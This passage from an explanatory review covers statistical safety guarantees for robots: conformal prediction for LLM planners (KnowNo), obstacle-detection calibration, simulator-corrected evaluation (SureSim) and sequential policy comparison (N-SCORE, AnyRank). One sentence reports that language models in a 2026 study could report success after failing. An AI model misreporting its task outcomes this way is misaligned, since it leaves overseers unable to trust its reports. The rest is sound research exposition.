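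| Sorting | No help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | none | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met the planning target in both of these tests, but the sorting robot asked for help at 58% of steps and finished only 8% of trials without any. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of tasks, although the target was 85%. The guarantee covers only the plan, so a robot that chooses the right bottle and then drops it fails the task despite having a correct plan. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the language model describes the scene completely and that the robot can carry out any action it selects.

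### Newer models and harder instructions

These tests used PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023. Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen scenarios, without a robot, on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that tended to favour options D and E over A and B. Calibration compensated for this bias, and 87% of the plans were correct, but the planner needed help in 86% of scenarios.

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, repeated the experiment on KnowNo's 300 kitchen tasks with the newer GPT-3.5-Turbo. The success rate was 79%, with help in 80% of cases, which they consider consistent with the original results. They then created 1,000 more complex kitchen tasks, each in an ambiguous and a clear version, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two of Meta's Llama models on them. KnowNo and the other conformal methods performed poorly. They usually produced prediction sets of similar size for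 both versions of a task, so a robot would ask for help almost always or almost never. KnowNo did no better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. In most cases, having the model name its best option and label it "certain" or "uncertain" was more accurate.

This result suggests that the probabilities of the letters are a poor guide to which instructions are ambiguous. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because Ivanova and colleagues looked for keywords from the intended action in each set and did not measure KnowNo's success rate.

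Newer models are better planners. In *From Language to Action* (2026), Claude 4 Sonnet completed every trial of two simulated tasks, although language models in the study could report success after failing. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra directly as a robot policy in 2,100 benchmark trials. Both studies measured how often the robot succeeded, and neither tested KnowNo. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Majumdar's group, found that reasoning models are typically overconfident and that deeper reasoning makes this worse. Having the models examine their own reasoning can improve their confidence estimates.

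Other researchers have applied the same kind of calibration to different models. *CoFineLLM* (2025) finetunes language-model planners for use with conformal prediction and keeps KnowNo's rule of scoring a sequence by its worst step. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calibrates a vision-language model that checks a robot's possible actions. *CPNav* (2026) does the same for a model that guides a robot searching for an object.

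### When the robot's own movement changes the data

KnowNo assumes the description of the scene is correct. *Perceive with Confidence* deals with the step before planning, in which a robot detects the obstacles around it.

Suppose a robot travels through 400 rooms, and an engineer uses the images it collects to calibrate its obstacle detector. Calibration makes the detected obstacles larger, so the planner chooses different routes. The robot then sees chairs from distances and angles that were rare in the calibration data, and the guarantee no longer applies. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. It can happen even if the new rooms come from the same distribution as the old ones.

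Their solution is to calibrate for every viewpoint, not just those along the robot's route. The pretrained detector draws 3D boxes around the obstacles. For each calibration room, the researchers calculate how far they would have to extend the boxes to cover all the visible obstacles from every robot state:

U = min q such that A ⊆ B(s) + q for every s in S.

Here A is the space that the obstacles occupy, B(s) is the space inside the boxes predicted from state s, and B(s) + q is that space after every side of each box has moved outward by q. Each room contributes one number, its worst case over all viewpoints. Conformal prediction then finds a threshold large enough for at least 85% of new rooms. In those rooms, the boxes expanded by this threshold cover the obstacles from every viewpoint, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner's route. This combines a worst case over viewpoints with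 an average over rooms, much as the group's 2021 funnel planner combined a worst case over wind with an average over obstacle courses.

Covering the worst case requires a large margin. Calibration in simulated rooms extended the boxes by 0.75 metres, compared with 0.05 metres for a version that averaged errors over viewpoints. Boxes enlarged this much could block the robot's way, but it can shrink them as it moves. In a room where the guarantee holds, every set of boxes contains the real obstacles, so the overlap between the sets does too, and the robot treats only this overlap as occupied. It plans within the space known to be free and avoids any state from which a collision would be inevitable.

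In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot using *Perceive with Confidence* had no collisions and never mistook part of a chair for free space. The averaging version made that mistake in 54% of rooms and collided in 14%. When the researchers gave the planner a stronger preference for moving towards the goal, the error rates rose to 2% for *Perceive with Confidence* and 64% for the averaging version. The guarantee, which allowed errors in 15% of rooms, was probably so cautious because it covered many viewpoints that the robot never visited.

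Finetuning the detector can reduce the margin, but it leaves fewer rooms for calibration. With 200 rooms for each, the margin was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 for finetuning and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%.

The researchers then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs, again with a safety target of 85%. It avoided collisions in 90% of trials, while the averaging version collided in half of them. With 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 98%, which is too wide to confirm that the robot met the target. The robot used its own camera and onboard computer, and the motion-capture system only recorded where the chairs were. In the group's earlier PAC-Bayes drone flights, motion capture had replaced the obstacle sensor.

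The experiments did not exactly match the theorem's assumptions. The simulated rooms used for calibration had one to five chairs, while the real rooms had four to eight. Calibration also checked 2,000 sampled positions rather than every possible viewpoint, leaving a gap similar to the one left by checking funnels at sampled instants.

The method also requires obstacles that stay still. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people respond to robots, so a new plan can change how they move and invalidate a guarantee calculated beforehand. Considering every position of the robot doesn't solve this problem. That paper's method instead simulates people's reactions to each plan and recalculates its prediction sets.

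### Objections to the guarantees

A planner with 85% average coverage can still perform very unevenly. Suppose one instruction in ten is dangerous to misunderstand. A planner could include the right action for 90% of the harmless instructions but only 40% of the dangerous ones and still achieve 85% overall. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) discusses this problem and describes variants that aim for the target within each group of cases. The engineer must define those groups and collect enough examples of each. KnowNo also counts all failures equally, whether the robot fetches the wrong drink or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Ivanova and colleagues mention a 2024 extension by Lidard, Majumdar and others that considers the risk of an uncertain action.

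KnowNo's guarantee also depends on people giving the right answers. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of trials, so if people were wrong 10% of the time, its planning success could fall by almost seven percentage points. The error rate may be higher than 10% when the questions are difficult. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people acting on requests written by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 73.9% of trials when they had access to reference information and in 57.5% when they did not. These results show that the assumption can fail, but not how often it would fail for KnowNo, because choosing an option from KnowNo's list is a different task.

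Calibration data can also become outdated. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting examples in its user's home, with the user explaining what each instruction meant. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. But *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that conformal guarantees do not strictly hold in use, because surroundings and operator behaviour change, hardware wears and sensors drift. According to *CLEAR* (2025), some conformal methods fail catastrophically after slight departures from their assumptions. PAC-Bayes bounds have the same weakness, though a pretrained model can be recalibrated without retraining.

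A guarantee can be valid even when the score behind it is uninformative. If a language model gives the right action almost no probability in more than 15% of calibration scenarios, the threshold must be so low that the planner keeps nearly every option. A robot that always asked for help would also meet the target. The RSS workshop's organizers asked whether the theoretical tools are "ultimately wrappers around heuristic measures of uncertainty" and whether the real value lies in better measures for particular tasks.

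### Calibrated video models

Majumdar's group has also tried to improve the confidence estimates themselves. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is about video models that predict what a camera will see if a robot takes certain actions. These models sometimes generate impossible events, such as a carrot appearing from nowhere in a robot's gripper.

The researchers trained a second network to estimate the probability that each small part of the predicted video is accurate. They did not use conformal prediction. Instead they used proper scoring rules, which penalize a network least, on average, when it reports the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is accurate and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

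p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p.

On recordings of real robot arms, the network marked the carrot and other impossible events as uncertain. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for a version with one fixed definition of accuracy and −0.17 for a more flexible version, so confidence was a useful but rough guide to error. Mei and colleagues report that the confidence estimates remained calibrated in 50 further recordings with unfamiliar objects, lighting or other changes, even when the videos became much worse. Their theoretical result applies only within the training distribution and assumes that training finds the best possible network. Unlike the conformal guarantees, it does not limit how often a robot will fail.

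## Measuring general-purpose robots, 2025 and 2026

A general-purpose robot policy is a single neural network that attempts whatever task a person describes. For example, π₀, developed by the company Physical Intelligence, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Conformal prediction can help a robot running such a policy decide when to ask for help, but it doesn't show whether a new version of the policy performs better than the old one.

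Majumdar's group therefore began to work on measuring finished policies. One reason, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), is that large datasets and complicated networks make design choices so opaque that nobody can work out their value from first principles. Majumdar and his co-authors don't present measurement as a replacement for the earlier guarantees, and only the order of the papers suggests that it is one.

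When measuring a policy's performance, the engineer doesn't need the prior or the divergence term of a PAC-Bayes bound, because the policy is finished before anyone samples the test environments. The guarantee still depends on the distribution of those environments.

### What twenty trials can show

A short calculation gives the wide 95% confidence interval for the drone's 18 successes in 20 flights. The low end is the success rate p at which 18 or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

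190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025.

This gives p ≈ 0.683. The same calculation for 18 or fewer successes gives a high end of 0.988. The result is compatible with a drone that crashes about once in 80 flights or one that crashes almost once in three.

Comparing two policies is even harder. Suppose a second policy had succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, against the first's 18. If the two were equally good and the 32 successes were divided between them by chance, the first would still get 18 or more about 12% of the time. Precision improves slowly with more trials, and estimating a 90% success rate to within five percentage points takes about 140. Most robotics studies report success rates based on 20 to 40 trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

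### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Badithela and colleagues tried to learn more from a few real trials by adding many simulated ones. A simulator is easy to run, but it gets friction, lighting and contact slightly wrong, so a robot's average score in simulation is off by an unknown amount. Their method, SureSim, estimates that error by testing the robot in some environments both in simulation and in reality.

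The engineer samples n + N environments, rebuilds each one in the simulator and runs the policy in all of them. The engineer then picks n at random and sets those up in the laboratory too. If f is the simulated score in an environment and Y the real one, both between 0 and 1, the estimate of the real average is

(average of f over all n + N environments) + (average of Y − f over the n paired ones).

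If a policy averages 0.70 in simulation, and its real scores on the paired environments average 0.06 lower than its simulated ones, its estimated real-world score is 0.64. The simulator's error enters the simulated average and the correction with opposite signs, so it cancels on average, however large it is.

A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise. Simulation helps only if the difference between the real and simulated scores, Y − f, varies less between environments than the real score Y does. When real and simulated scores are equally spread out, their correlation must be above 0.5. Badithela and colleagues get a confidence interval that is valid for a finite number of trials with a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which requires knowing only the lowest and highest possible scores. The proof assumes that all the environments are independent samples from one distribution.

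They tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The first policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could do the same with other objects. Each object's score was an average over five starting positions, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the 90% confidence interval was on average 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. That is equivalent to needing over 25% fewer real trials.

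For a version of π₀ finetuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers left out the starting position that π₀ found hardest, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and simulation saved nothing. Adding simulated trials eventually stops helping, because the second term of the estimate depends only on the paired trials. In a check that went up to 50,000 simulated trials, the interval had almost stopped shrinking by 5,000.

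The experiments depart from the theorem in their extra simulated objects, which came from an existing collection of 3D models and had no real counterparts, since nobody has thousands of real objects with matching models. The researchers removed models unlike anything among the 120 objects. But if the remaining models were easier or harder to handle than those 120, the simulator's error would no longer cancel.

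In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. They write that engineers would need to recompute SureSim's correction once a retrained policy changes the data the correction applies to.

### Stopping a comparison early

If an engineer compares a new policy with an old one by checking the results after every few trials until the difference is significant, each check adds another chance of mistaking luck for improvement. A test with a 5% error rate for one check can therefore have a much higher error rate over many. Fixing the number of trials in advance avoids this problem but wastes trials when the difference is obvious early.

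Snyder and colleagues offer a way to check after every trial. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at X₀ = 1. After each pair of trials, in which the old policy scores r₀ and the new one r₁, the engineer updates it:

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)).

If X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%, the engineer stops and declares the new policy better. The number ξ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on earlier trials but not on the current pair.

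X behaves like the fortune of a gambler who bets on the new policy in every round, with ξ as the size of the bet. If the new policy is no better on average, the gambler's expected fortune never grows. By Ville's inequality, a fortune that starts at 1 then has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. This limit covers the whole game, so checking the results early doesn't weaken it.

With ξ = 0.5, a round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, and a round in which only the old one succeeds halves X. Eight wins without a loss are enough to stop, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. N-SCORE adjusts ξ as results come in so that X grows quickly when the new policy is better. The guarantee requires independent trials under unchanged conditions and scores with known limits.

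Ville's inequality limits how often a new policy that is no better than the old one wins the comparison. The main theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* instead limits the chance that a declared winner is no better, which Ville's inequality doesn't establish. If only 10 of 100 new policies were real improvements, a test with a 5% error rate could declare four or five false winners alongside at most ten true ones.

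Snyder and colleagues replayed recorded trials for most of their tests. One source was Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which used blind, randomized trials to compare policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on a single task. The totals below cover both policies on five tasks in each setting and include all the trials from any comparison that N-SCORE couldn't decide.

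| Setting | Fixed number of trials | N-SCORE, success or failure only | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Hardware | 500 | 388 | 286 |

Most of this saving comes from stopping early and from finer scores, not from how N-SCORE chooses ξ. On the same hardware data with partial credit, a sequential test based on Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's method needed only 260 trials. N-SCORE did better on continuous scores from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced collection of real robot trials, where it separated four policies in 1,419 trials. The other test used 1,881 and failed to separate two of them.

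Partial credit also measures how far a policy gets on average rather than how often it finishes. On two hardware tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, N-SCORE showed that the pretrained policy made more progress on average, but not that it finished more often.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, including Majumdar, 2026) extends the method to rankings. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and splitting a 10% error allowance equally would leave less than 0.5% for each. Once a pair is settled, AnyRank passes its allowance on to the undecided pairs. It limits the chance of getting even one pair in the wrong order, no matter when the engineer stops the trials. On four RoboArena policies, it needed about half as many trials as an equal split. Engineers can also supply a guess at the ranking from a simulator or video model. A useless guess doesn't invalidate the result, but in one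 test a good guess only cut the number of trials from 204 to 195.

AnyRank often leaves a ranking incomplete. After 5,106 trials of seven policies, it couldn't separate the top five. The method behind RoboArena's leaderboard always produces a full ranking, and after 1,200 trials of four policies it placed one called PG-Diff above π₀-FAST. With all the data, AnyRank placed π₀-FAST above PG-Diff.

### Physical and semantic safety

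Engineers using these methods must decide for themselves what counts as a failure. In the position paper *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, including Majumdar, argue that roboticists have defined failure too narrowly.

Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states, such as an arm touching a bystander. Sinha and colleagues credit methods built on this definition with "strong assurances on physical safety" for vehicles, drones and space robots. These methods include Lyapunov functions and reachability analysis, which finds the states from which a robot can no longer avoid failure.

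Semantic safety means following common-sense rules, such as not serving peanuts to someone who is allergic or not leaving a blanket on a space heater. Sinha and colleagues write that the older formalisms "often fall short" here. The engineer would need a state space that includes who is allergic as well as where the peanuts are, and how such facts change, and nobody could list all the rules.

The methods that Sinha and colleagues group under physical safety include probabilistic ones, such as chance-constrained programming, which limits the probability of entering the unsafe set. An engineer has to describe the unsafe set for those methods too, so the need to describe it is not in itself an argument for distribution-based guarantees.

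Testing does avoid that step. Someone watching a trial can mark it as a failure because the guest was allergic, without having a formula for allergies, and SureSim or N-SCORE can use that label as it is. But somebody has to think of including an allergic guest in the tests, or the measured failure rate will leave out that danger.

For robots in use, Sinha and colleagues favour more work on conformal prediction, because engineers can add it to a large model without access to the training data. They doubt that uncertainty alone will reveal every dangerous situation, and warn that a robot that asks for help too often, as KnowNo's did in some tests, can overwhelm people. They also want safeguards that work without human help, such as reachability analysis applied to a learned world model, a network that predicts the result of each action.

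Latent safety filters extend a worst-case method beyond collisions, but their proofs now apply to the learned model. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) warn that these filters can miss new hazards and confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe. Their method uses the model's uncertainty to steer the robot away from known and unseen failures.

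The position paper comes closest to endorsing the group's statistical work in its discussion of evaluation. Sinha and colleagues write that a safety case, the argument that a robot is safe enough to deploy, must rely heavily on tests. Most of these tests have to be offline, since testing for danger on a real robot is itself dangerous, and they cite SureSim on how to combine offline tests with a few real trials. They also want evaluation to continue over time and to separate failures by severity. A single bound on the average failure rate wouldn't separate them.

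Wan and colleagues, who are outside Majumdar's group, take a similar view of worst-case methods. In their survey, formal methods give the strongest guarantees, but only where the safety rule, state estimate and dynamics model fit the task. They also report that policies that complete more tasks are not safer in benchmarks that check safety separately from success, so even a precise success rate can't replace a measure of safety.

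Statistical guarantees are also harder to give for general-purpose robots. Sinha and colleagues consider "out-of-distribution" increasingly ill-defined for models trained on internet-scale data. This mainly affects methods that compare new inputs with the training data. SureSim and conformal prediction don't make that comparison, but they need a representative sample, and nobody knows how to draw one for a robot that accepts any request. Sinha and colleagues treat deliberate misuse as a separate source of risk. People who misuse a robot on purpose don't choose their requests at random, so an average over ordinary users gives no useful bound on the harm they can do.

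### How many trials a rare failure needs

Separating failures by severity also raises the number of trials, because the gravest failures should be the rarest. If n independent trials produce no failure, an engineer can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most ε once

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or roughly n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε.

Showing with 90% confidence that a robot fails at most 5% of the time takes 45 trials without a failure. With one failure it takes 77 trials, and with three it takes 132, according to *CORE-RL* (2026). At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so ruling out a harm that happens more than once in 100,000 tasks takes 300,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes per trial, one robot would have to work continuously for almost three years. For a rate of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of three billion trials.

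Simulated trials don't remove this difficulty. A failure that the simulator can't reproduce and that doesn't occur in 60 real trials could still happen in almost 5% of environments. Importance sampling tests dangerous cases more often and then gives each one less weight in the average. It reduced the number of trials needed on several benchmarks in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), but calculating the weights requires knowing how likely each case is in ordinary use.

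Majumdar's IRoM Lab wants to use world models to generate the unusual situations in which a policy might fail, since "real failures are rare and expensive to find". This could help engineers repair a policy before release, but it wouldn't measure how often such situations arise.

Worst-case proofs can reduce testing. If a proof rules out failure everywhere except in a region containing a share w of all cases, engineers only have to sample that region. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that this reduces the number of trials by a factor of 1/w, so a proof for 99.9% of cases cuts three billion trials to three million. A reachability proof might reduce the testing needed for a robot's collisions, but it doesn't rule out any case of serving peanuts to the wrong guest, so w stays at 1 for that failure.
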